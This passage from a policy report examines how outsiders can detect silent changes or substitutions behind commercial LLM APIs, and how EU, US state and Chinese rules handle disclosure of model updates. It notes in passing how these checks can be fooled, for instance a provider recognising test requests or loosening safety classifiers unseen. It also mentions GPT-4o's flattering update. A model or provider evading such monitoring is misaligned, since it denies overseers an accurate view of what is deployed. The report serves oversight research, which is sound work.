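where *x* and *x′* are replies from one service and *y* and *y′* are replies from the other. The result is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when replies from the same service resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other one. According to *AgentProv* (2026), it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Those comparisons were with a reference copy, so a flagged provider may have been serving a different configuration from the first day and never changed it.

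*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The tester generates many replies to the same prompt with her own copy of the model, scores these and the service's reply by how likely their words are under her copy, and notes where the service's reply ranks. If the service runs the same model, its ranks over many prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest, and a standard test measures how far they depart from that. The tester needs the model's weights, so she can use the method for Llama or Qwen but not for Claude or GPT-6.

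Newer work suggests that these tests work less well once they have to tolerate legitimate differences between providers. A provider may set a different default temperature, penalise repetition or add a system prompt without telling anyone. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies adjusted their versions of both tests so that a range of such settings would rarely trigger them. When limited to 200 requests, neither adjusted test ever detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model.

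Their own method first finds the temperature at which the whole batch of replies looks most typical of the claimed model, which absorbs many of the honest differences. It then counts the replies that still look very unlikely. For each reply, the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where *s* is how surprising each token is under the claimed model, *H* is how surprising a token at that position should be on average, and σ² is the variance. Replies with a score above 3 count as anomalies. On 26 endpoints that the researchers took to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

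In one of the three failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform at its default settings. The method never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Verifiers most need to distinguish a developer's consecutive versions, which are often closely related. The method also requires access to the weights.

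Tests for unannounced changes involve a choice between sensitivity and robustness. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares its greedy answers. A change in the serving stack flips these answers far less often than it alters a distribution of long replies. The paper leaves out methods that compare an endpoint with its own past, on the grounds that resellers change their configurations too often for the past to be a useful baseline. A test unaffected by changes in the serving stack would suit a foreign office that wanted a list of weights, but not an institute that had measured refusals, since a new system prompt can make the institute's findings out of date just as retraining can.

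### Text-only monitoring of closed models

Two recent methods work on closed models without log probabilities or a copy of the weights. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, present Stability Monitor, a service that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. It turns the replies into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content, and compares each new batch with a baseline using the energy distance

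$$E=2\,E\lVert X-Y\rVert-E\lVert X-X'\rVert-E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

which is zero if the two distributions are the same. A permutation test gives a p-value for each batch. Because the service checks repeatedly, it combines the p-values with a technique that allows for repeated looks at the data, and it declares a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold.

In controlled trials, the researchers changed a model's family, version, serving software, numerical precision or temperature. They detected every change in the next batch except a shift in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 batches to detect. In November 2025 they monitored several companies that host the open model Kimi K2. Nearly every batch from DeepInfra triggered a new alarm, while Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no change.

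Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simpler questions that ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have stable and peculiar preferences when they do this. The tester asks each of five questions 50 times and compares how often the model picks each option with how often it appears in 1,000 stored reference answers to that question. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and a formula that gives extra weight to small p-values combines the five into one.

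The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and tried every model as a secret replacement for every other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. One audit cost an estimated $0.035 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.048 for Sonnet 5.5. Most of the other studies did not include current commercial models like these. But the researchers replaced one whole model with another, so the results are weak evidence of whether the test would detect a light retraining of GPT-6 Sol under the same name. Changes in settings can also affect the result. For some models, even a minor configuration override caused the test to reject an unchanged model.

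### OpenAI's own fingerprint

Replies from OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface can include a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request. Developers were supposed to treat a new value as a sign that something had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the same prompt to six model names with the temperature at zero and every other setting fixed. The dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different values, and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163. Even the steadiest name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37, and its most common value accounted for only 18.8% of replies. A verifier who raised an alarm at every new value would therefore raise alarms repeatedly.

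The values could still have helped an outsider work out which snapshot an alias stood for. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of them with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two snapshots, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot.

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that so much variation in the backend would also defeat tests that treat a model's replies as a direct sign of its identity. But Chauvin and colleagues monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06 for about half a year in 2025 and saw no large shift in its log probabilities. The two studies cover different months, but it seems likely that many of the backend configurations behind a snapshot give nearly the same replies, and that the field records differences too small to matter. OpenAI doesn't document what the field's values mean. Its newer documentation marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface doesn't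 include it.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra

Log probabilities are also becoming harder to get. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own service. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it told developers that the model does not support log probabilities or custom values for temperature or top_p (which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens).

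OpenAI's announcement gives no reason. Chauvin and colleagues mention that researchers have used log probabilities to extract confidential details of commercial models, including the width of their internal layers, so the company may have been concerned about security. The cheapest and most sensitive tests no longer work on its most capable model. None of the studies behind the methods in the table tested Astra, so the last column is inferred from what each method requires.

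| Method | What the tester needs | Use on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | Impossible |
| Border input tracking | A temperature near zero and a visible first token | Impossible in its published form |
| Rank-based uniformity test; API-TAIL | A copy of the weights | Impossible for outsiders |
| Model equality testing | Text only | Possible, but probably blind to small changes |
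| Stability Monitor | Text from 800 short requests | Possible |
| Five multiple-choice questions | Text from 250 short requests | Possible, with unknown sensitivity to small changes |

Border input tracking fails on Astra for two reasons. At an ordinary temperature, a broken tie moves the probabilities by only a fraction of a percentage point, as in the example above. Astra also can't run with reasoning turned off, and if the first token belongs to hidden reasoning, the tester has nothing to compare. Chauvin and colleagues had to give up on two of OpenAI's open models on Amazon's service because of this second problem.

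The text-only methods should still work, because a tester can compare Astra at its default settings in March and in June. They will cost more than the published figures if each short answer comes with a paid stretch of reasoning, and reasoning may also make the answers vary in new ways. A tester who found no change could say with some confidence that OpenAI had not swapped in a very different model, but not that the weights were the same.

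### What an alarm leaves open

A detected change can have different causes. Together AI's customers were suddenly getting replies from a different model. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. On an endpoint run by Chutes, Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. From the outside, all three appear as a shift in the distribution of replies. None of the tests measures whether a model has become more dangerous or more willing to help with an attack, so an institute that gets an alarm still has to rerun its safety evaluation.

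A test that finds no change is not conclusive either. A one-letter prompt would probably never trigger a safety classifier, so a provider could loosen the classifier for cyberattack requests, or change the model that takes over after a refusal, without affecting the replies to "x". Tests of an endpoint also miss changes to the system prompt in a consumer app. A tester could add some borderline requests of the kind her institute evaluates, but each one costs more than a single-token request and may lead the provider to restrict her account. A provider that can recognise test requests could also defeat any of these methods.

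The tests also depend on replies saved before the change. An institute that wants to know in June whether its March report still applies has to collect those replies in March, while it can still query the model it tested. For GPT-6 Sol, Miao and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 reference replies at $0.69.

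## Which model updates existing law requires developers to report

An outside tester can find that a model's replies have shifted, but only the developer knows what it changed. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose some of these changes, and China has required filings for longer. As of December 2026, the EU and California rules are in force. New York's start on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois duties with set dates begin in 2027 and 2028.

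All these laws are clearest about the release of a new model. For updates to a model already in service, they use words such as "substantially" and "materially", and developers mostly decide for themselves whether an update qualifies.

### California leaves the test to the developer

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has applied since January 1, 2026, and its reporting rules are in section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of any new frontier model or "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer doesn't have to send the report to any authority, and a system card or model card is enough if it contains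 the required items.

Those items are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. The list doesn't include a model ID, a description of what changed or the name of the version being replaced, so a foreign office could be unable to match the report to a name on an endpoint even if the company complied fully.

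SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A frontier developer with less revenue has the same duty to report but doesn't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test it applies.

A company's own test binds it to some extent. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company that found its test inconvenient could narrow it, release an update under the narrower test and tell the public about the change a few weeks later.

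AB 2013, an older California law mentioned in SB 53's summary, requires developers to publish documentation of their training data whenever they release a generative AI system or substantially modify one. It defines substantial modification to cover any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. That definition would fairly clearly cover OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but it applies only to AB 2013, which concerns training data and not how the model behaves.

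Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. SB 53 has no such definition of "substantially modified", and the review does not cover that term.

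The computing threshold can turn a small update into a reportable one. SB 53 adds the operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to those of the original training run. If *C*₀ is the original computation and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the updates, a model becomes a frontier model when

$$C_0+c_1+c_2+\dots>10^{26}$$

Suppose a company trains a model with 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations and then makes three updates of 3 × 10²⁴ each. The total passes the threshold at the third update, and the company presumably has to report a new frontier model, even if that update changed the model little. A rival whose model started at 3 × 10²⁶ could make an update ten times as large without crossing a numerical threshold, and would only have to consult its own framework.

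SB 53 doesn't require public reports on two kinds of model. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so a company can send a checkpoint to a safety institute without publishing anything. For models it uses only internally, a large developer sends confidential risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months.

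SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but few of the faults described earlier would qualify. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. The person who altered Grok's system prompt in May 2025 didn't change the weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

### New York and Illinois use the same words

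New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's trigger, computing threshold and list of contents almost word for word. It does not define a substantial modification either, and leaves large developers to set the test in their frameworks.

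New York does add a register of developers. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the matching bill in the other chamber, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner after a "material change" to the information in it. That information consists of the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a company could replace every model it sells without having to renew the statement early. The office will publish a list of developers, but not of their models.

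The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same trigger and the same gap. Its disclosure statement, due from January 1, 2027, also concerns the company and must be renewed every year. The Act sets no separate start date for the transparency reports. Large developers don't have to publish a framework under Illinois law until January 1, 2028, so Illinois may require them to report on substantially modified models before it requires them to explain what "substantially modified" means. The framework a company publishes for California will probably provide that explanation in the meantime.

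Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A foreign office could collect these files automatically, but Illinois doesn't prescribe a common set of fields and, like California, doesn't require a model ID.

The second addition is a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor could therefore check whether the developer used its own test for substantial modifications when classifying that year's updates. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within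 30 days of receiving it. That is slow for a verifier who wants to know which model is running today, but the audit might discourage a company from calling a major retraining minor.

All three states put the duty on the company that trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. A reseller has nothing to report under the RAISE Act if it points an alias at a different model, as OpenRouter does, or stores the weights in fewer bits to save money.

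### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, a duty set out in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask for the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to send it after each update. The rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

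Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of a voluntary Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models. Kodama and Chen note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it and Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns that such a company may face more requests for information, including about "modifications made to general-purpose AI models throughout their entire lifecycle".

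Those guidelines, published in July 2025, also address when a changed model is still the same model. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and anything the same provider later does to it, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. Two flagships with different names could therefore legally be one model if the company built both from the same pre-training run. Anyone else who modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

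This matters because the Act requires early notice for each model. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can be well before release. If a retrained version is still the same model, the provider has presumably given that notice already and doesn't have to repeat it.

The Code deals with versions more directly by requiring signatories to write a Model Report for the AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report must include the system prompt and describe the versions that are or will be available, including how their risks and safeguards differ. Under the Code's glossary, versions of one model may differ in fine-tuning, in the tools they can use or in their safeguards. None of the American laws comes as close to requiring a list of versions, or requires as much information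 about parts of the system other than the model's weights.

A signatory to the Code must update its report when it has good reason to think that something has "materially undermined" its case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do because of further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market.

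This trigger depends on a model's risks rather than its behaviour. A retrained model might answer half of all questions differently, but the company would have nothing to update unless the change weakened the case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, to be subtle, so it would hardly have believed beforehand that the update undermined a safety case built on those four risks.

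For their most capable models, signatories must also send the AI Office a new report at least every six months, with a changelog, a version number and the date of the change. The changelog and version number are for the report, not the model. A signatory can skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

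#### Models that count as similarly safe

A company can claim this status for a model by comparing it with a "safe reference model", usually one that has already been through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. Three conditions apply to each systemic risk.

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-related ability. Small margins of error don't count, nor do minor gains that add no material risk.
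3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

For such comparisons, the Code treats each version as a separate model, so a company can compare an update with the version it replaces. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* had argued for this approach, on the grounds that an update that adds no capability and weakens no safeguard shouldn't need a new assessment from scratch. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company doesn't have to produce the six-monthly report or publish a summary. Kodama and Chen add that the company doesn't need outside evaluators either. It still has to justify the claim in its Model Report.

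The lighter treatment suits a company that ships small updates every few weeks, but outsiders get the least information about updates the company considers harmless. The second condition measures a model's ability, while its willingness to refuse falls under the third, which depends on what the company knows. A retrained model that scored the same but refused less could qualify for the lighter treatment if nobody had tested its refusals properly. The Code does require a safety margin for uncertainty. A reference model can also lose its status, and the company then has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

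The full Model Report goes only to the AI Office. The public gets a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the company can remove commercially sensitive information from it. A verifier outside the EU would probably not find the description of versions in that summary.

### China's filings

China regulates services more than models. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, set up a filing procedure that the interim measures on generative AI of August 2023 apply to chatbots and similar services. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. If the filed information changes, the provider must amend the filing within ten working days of the change.

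A filing covers the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and text for publication. A company that retrained a chatbot under the same name might change only the self-assessment, and the rules don't specify how large a change in the model makes that document out of date. The regulator publishes lists of filed services, which include each service's name but not the version of its weights.

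Rules from 2018 on security assessments also require a provider to submit an assessment before it launches a service of this kind, adds functions of this kind to an existing service, or adopts new technology that substantially changes how the service works and, as a result, its power to influence opinion. A major model upgrade could meet the last condition. But the test concerns influence over the public, so an upgrade that made a model much better at hacking but no more persuasive would not obviously require an assessment.

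### Four updates under each law

Four updates, three of them based on cases described earlier, show how much these triggers leave open.

- A company releases a new flagship, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026.
- It moves an alias to a snapshot that has been on sale for four weeks, as OpenAI did with gpt-realtime-mini.
- It repairs the image encoder of a model released three days before and keeps the ID, as OpenAI did with gpt-6-sol.
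- It changes the system prompt of a product already in service, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Code to 25 words between steps.

The table assumes that every model is above the computing thresholds and that the company has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the European Code. For China, it assumes that a Chinese company makes the same four updates to a public chatbot. The American column covers all three state laws, including the two not yet fully in force.

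| Update | California, New York, Illinois | EU Code of Practice | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | **Yes.** Public report on the company's website, by the time of release | **Yes.** Model Report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | **Yes.** Security assessment to the authorities before launch; algorithm filing within ten working days after |
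| Alias moved to a model already on sale | **No** | **No**, unless it materially changes how people use the model | **Unclear.** Amended filing within ten working days if filed information changes |
| Repaired image encoder | **Unclear.** Public report by release if the company's own test counts the repair as substantial | **Unclear.** Updated report to the AI Office within five business days of internal approval, if the repair materially affects the risk case | **Unclear.** As for the alias |
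| Changed system prompt | **Unclear, probably no** | **Unclear, usually no.** The new prompt appears in the next report | **Unclear.** As for the alias |

Only the first row has a plain "yes" throughout. The alias is nearly as simple in the West. The company deploys nothing new when it switches the alias to a newer snapshot, because that snapshot was already on sale, and any report was due when it first went on sale. If the model behind the alias is itself new, as seems to happen with chat-latest, the company may owe a report on that model, though American law doesn't require it to mention the alias.

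The repaired encoder is the hardest case. In California, a company could reasonably treat a bug fix as too small to be a substantial modification. In Europe, the same fix might be grounds for an update, because the Code's grounds include any development suggesting that the earlier risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". That could apply if OpenAI used the faulty encoder when it tested gpt-6-sol on computer use, which the Code lists among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. If OpenAI ran those tests before the fault appeared, the repair only restored the model it had already assessed. An outsider can't tell which of these applies without knowing when the fault began.

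SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that infers from "the input it receives" how to generate outputs. A system prompt is part of that input, so changing it probably doesn't modify the model. The EU's Code also treats the prompt as something a company gives to the model, but still requires the company to report it. Adding an instruction to write at most 25 words between steps would hardly affect any systemic risk. Deleting an instruction to refuse help with cyberattacks might, and the company would then have to update its report before making the change. If someone edited the prompt without authorisation, as happened with Grok in May 2025, the company could update the report only after finding out, and the Code allows a reasonable time from then.

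### Whether anyone must hear before the change

Even when an update clearly must be reported, the notice may come at the same time as the change or after it. In the American states, a company can publish its transparency report at the moment it deploys the modified model, which leaves a verifier no time to test the new version before customers use it.

The EU's Code requires a company to complete its assessment of an updated model before release, but lets it give the AI Office the report afterwards. Suppose a company approves an updated Model Report on Monday, September 7, 2026 and releases the retrained model the next day. It has five business days from its internal approval to give the AI Office access, so the deadline is Monday, September 14, six days after release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may delay by up to 15 more business days,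 until October 5, but it must supply an interim report without delay that includes its reasons for accepting the risk. The description of versions and the system prompt can wait for the full report.

China's 2018 rules come closest to requiring notice before an update to a service already in use, though only for changes that affect the service's influence on public opinion. Under the European Code and the three state laws, customers can receive an update that changes a model's behaviour before any authority hears of it. No law in the table sets a notice period for behaviour-changing updates in general.

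New York could add a duty to report model updates without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples are information after incidents, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of the companies' frameworks. Model updates are not among the examples, but the list is expressly non-exhaustive.

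## Proposals and precedents for advance notice of updates

A law requiring developers to notify an authority before customers receive a behaviour-changing update would have to specify which changes count, how early the notice must come, what the notice must contain and who receives it. It would also need an exception for emergencies and a penalty for developers that don't comply. Proposals for AI have concentrated on which changes count. Regulators of cars, medical devices, stock exchanges and nuclear plants have had to settle the other points too, and two of them later replaced their first approach.

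### Which changes to report

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, published by The Future Society, proposes grading updates by type. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to a new platform would get a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance gains and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and the article says developers should be encouraged to make safety improvements. It calls for clear thresholds between these classes but doesn't propose any. Because it is more about assessment than notice, it doesn't specify a notice period or an authority to notify. Another weakness of grading by type is that the developer has to classify an update before anyone knows its effect. For example, OpenAI would probably have classed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as a minor improvement.

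*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register any frontier model with their national government before releasing it to the public. Similar models could share an entry as a "family", much as American drug makers can register several strengths of one medicine together. A new version would need a complete entry only if it exceeded the most capable version in its family by, for example, 20% in size, training computation, amount of training data or score on a test of dangerous abilities. For any other version, the developer would report only its name. Every entry would need checking twice a year.

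The 20% rule leaves more room than it seems to. If each version becomes the yardstick for the next, a developer could release four in a row that each used 19% more computation than the one before. Together they would double it (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0), and the developer would have reported four names. The twice-yearly check should eventually correct the figures. The proposal also accepts reported computation that is within 10% of the true value. A developer that overstated the old version by 10% and understated the new one by 10% could report an increase of 20% when the real one was

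$$1.2\times\frac{1.1}{0.9}\approx 1.47$$

or 47%.

A threshold like this mostly measures the resources the developer put into a change. A law could instead cover any change to parts of the system such as the weights or the system prompt, or any update that shifts the model's results on agreed tests by more than a set amount.

A rule that requires notice of specific changes, such as changes to the weights or system prompt, is the easiest to apply. Engineers know whether they have changed a file, and an auditor can compare hashes from before and after. But such a rule covers only the changes its drafters thought of. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning on March 4, 2026, it changed neither the weights nor the system prompt, so a rule limited to those two would not have required notice. The same rule could also require unnecessary notices, because system prompts often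 include the current date and, on a literal reading, the developer would have to announce that change every day.

The amount of computation used for an update is a poor guide to its effect on a model's behaviour. xAI needed no training computation to bring back the old instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025, so a threshold based on computation, however low, would have missed that update. Yet a developer that used 25% more computation to teach a model Welsh and Icelandic would have to file a complete entry, from which a verifier concerned with cyberattacks would learn very little.

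Measured effect comes closest to what a verifier wants to know, but it depends on the choice of tests. An effect threshold based on OpenAI's own tests would have missed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. False alarms are the other problem. Some come from superficial changes, such as the new formatting that made code from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 seem less likely to run. Others come from chance. Suppose the law requires notice whenever a score moves by five percentage points or more in either direction, on a 500-question test where the model usually scores about 60%. The standard error of the difference between two runs is 3.1 points, so a model that has not changed at all would cross the line about 11% of the time. If there are *m* independent tests, each with a false-alarm probability α, the probability of at least one false alarm is

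$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With ten tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 68%, so a developer that retested every month would file an unnecessary report in most months. Raising each test to 4,800 questions would almost eliminate these false alarms, but the developer would then have to run 48,000 questions on every candidate update.

### An identifier for approved software

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), gives car makers a broad duty to check software updates and a narrower duty to report them. It came into force on January 22, 2021. According to the software company itemis, manufacturers must assess every update, whether installed wirelessly or in a workshop, for its effect on the vehicle's official approval. They give each set of software relevant to approval an identifier, the RXSWIN, and must be able to show at any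 time which software versions it refers to.

In an example from the certification company UL, the identifier for steering software starts with RX79, because UN Regulation 79 governs steering, and continues with the manufacturer's own number for a specific version of the software. An update to the radio would not change the identifier.

Something similar would be attractive for AI. A model could have one identifier for its refusal of cyberattack requests and another for its handling of images, and the developer would change each only when an update could affect the findings in that area. An institute that reported on refusals in March would then need to check only the refusal identifier to see whether a later update could have affected its findings.

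The identifier is harder to apply to language models. A car's steering software is separate from its radio, and a regulation specifies what the steering has to do. A language model uses the same weights for everything, so a developer might have to change every identifier at once after retraining, and no regulation sets how often a model must refuse. An inspector who doubts a car maker's declaration can also examine the car. The identifier would probably work better for the separate parts of the serving stack, such as classifiers and image encoders.

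The car rules have also had difficulties. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, called for harmonised national laws so that manufacturers could send approval-relevant updates to cars already on the road. An international approval did not settle what each country's registration law allowed. A later working paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, proposed deleting a requirement to declare software versions every time they are updated, on the grounds that manufacturers already declare them for each relevant regulation.

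### How early the notice must come

In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a requirement very similar to a duty to give advance notice of AI updates. Stock exchanges and similar bodies would have to notify the SEC in writing at least 30 days before each planned "material" change to their computer systems. The SEC's examples of material changes included any reconfiguration that altered a system's throughput or storage by more than 5%.

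The SEC had estimated 60 such changes a year. BATS, an exchange operator, replied that the rule might require reports on as many as 60 a week. Other firms pointed out that they now improved their software through frequent small changes, and that a 30-day wait for each would push them towards large, infrequent changes, which they considered riskier. A similar rule for AI could also encourage developers to bundle their changes, which might produce more failures like that of GPT-4o in April 2025, which OpenAI blamed on a combination of changes.

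In the final rule, Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, the SEC replaced the 30-day notice with a quarterly report. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an exchange describes its material changes for the quarter just ended, the current one and the next. The SEC also dropped its definition of "material" and let each exchange write its own reasonable criteria, much as California lets developers decide what "substantially modified" means. SEC staff cannot use the reports to veto or delay a change. The *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) still lists the quarterly reports among exchanges' duties.

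If the proposal had applied to OpenAI in 2026, a report due by July 30 would have covered April to December, including any retraining already planned for the autumn. OpenAI would have had to report its September 25 repair of gpt-6-sol by October 30, five weeks later. A retraining decided on in August and released in September would also have first appeared in the October report. A verifier would therefore get early warning of slow, expensive projects and a reliable record of quick ones after they happened.

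Quarterly reports can also cover a series of small changes that add up to a large one, which was one of the SEC's reasons for preferring them. But the SEC wanted the reports mainly to stay informed about exchanges' systems, and it conceded that changes too small to be material could also disrupt markets. A comparable change in AI is the routine load-balancing adjustment that made Anthropic's misrouting more widespread in August 2025. The comparison with exchanges is also weaker because an exchange's members notice when trading stops, whereas a model that has begun to refuse less often keeps answering, and most of its users will have no complaint.

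Notice before each change can work where there are fewer changes. An older SEC rule, Regulation ATS, requires private trading venues to give 20 days' notice before a material change to how they operate, and the SEC left that requirement in place. One operator said it often settled the details of a change shortly before it wanted to go live, then had to wait out the notice period.

Countries with nuclear material under international safeguards give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design information about their plants so that it can plan inspections. Under Code 3.1, a 1976 provision, they normally had to report a new plant at least 180 days before it first received nuclear material. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains that this left the IAEA too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s the agency began asking for the information as soon as a country decides to build a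 plant. Under this modified Code 3.1, the first submission can be brief. The country adds detail during preliminary design, construction and commissioning, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Rule or proposal | Deadline for notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code 3.1 (1976) | Normally 180 days before the plant receives nuclear material | IAEA replaced it from the early 1990s |
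| Modified Code 3.1 | When the country decides to build | In use, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021 |
| Regulation SCI, as proposed | 30 days before each material change | SEC dropped it |
| Regulation SCI, as adopted | 30 days after each quarter, with plans for the next | Still required in 2024 |
| Regulation ATS | 20 days before a material change in operation | SEC kept it |
| *AI Model Registries* | Before public release | Proposal |

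An AI developer could likewise give a bare notice when it decides to retrain a model and fill in the details as they become known. McKernon and colleagues decided against early registration for now. A developer can't report a model's abilities or its total training computation before training ends, and many models never reach the public, so the authority would collect much unreliable information, often about models that are never released. They accept that governments will eventually need to see models during development, since a model can cause harm before release. They also rejected quarterly updates because these would create constant administrative pressure, although exchange operators had asked the SEC for quarterly reports as the less burdensome option.

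The nuclear timetable suits plants that take years to build and that the IAEA can monitor by satellite. A developer can decide on a round of post-training, complete it and release the result within weeks, and satellite images of the data centre would show no change. For most updates, notice when the developer decides to proceed would therefore come only slightly earlier than notice before release, though for a new flagship model it could come many months earlier.

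### What the notice contains

The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would record each version's name, release date, status, size, training computation, training data, security measures and test results. The list in their executive summary does not include the system prompt or a description of what changed since the previous version. A verifier could use an entry to confirm that a new version existed, but would have to test the new version to learn how it differed. The Future Society recommends standardised public documentation for all model changes, but does not specify which fields it should include.

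A regulator can also ask for one notice that covers a series of updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a three-part "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device, as described in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

1. A description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer intends to make.
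2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each one, with the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

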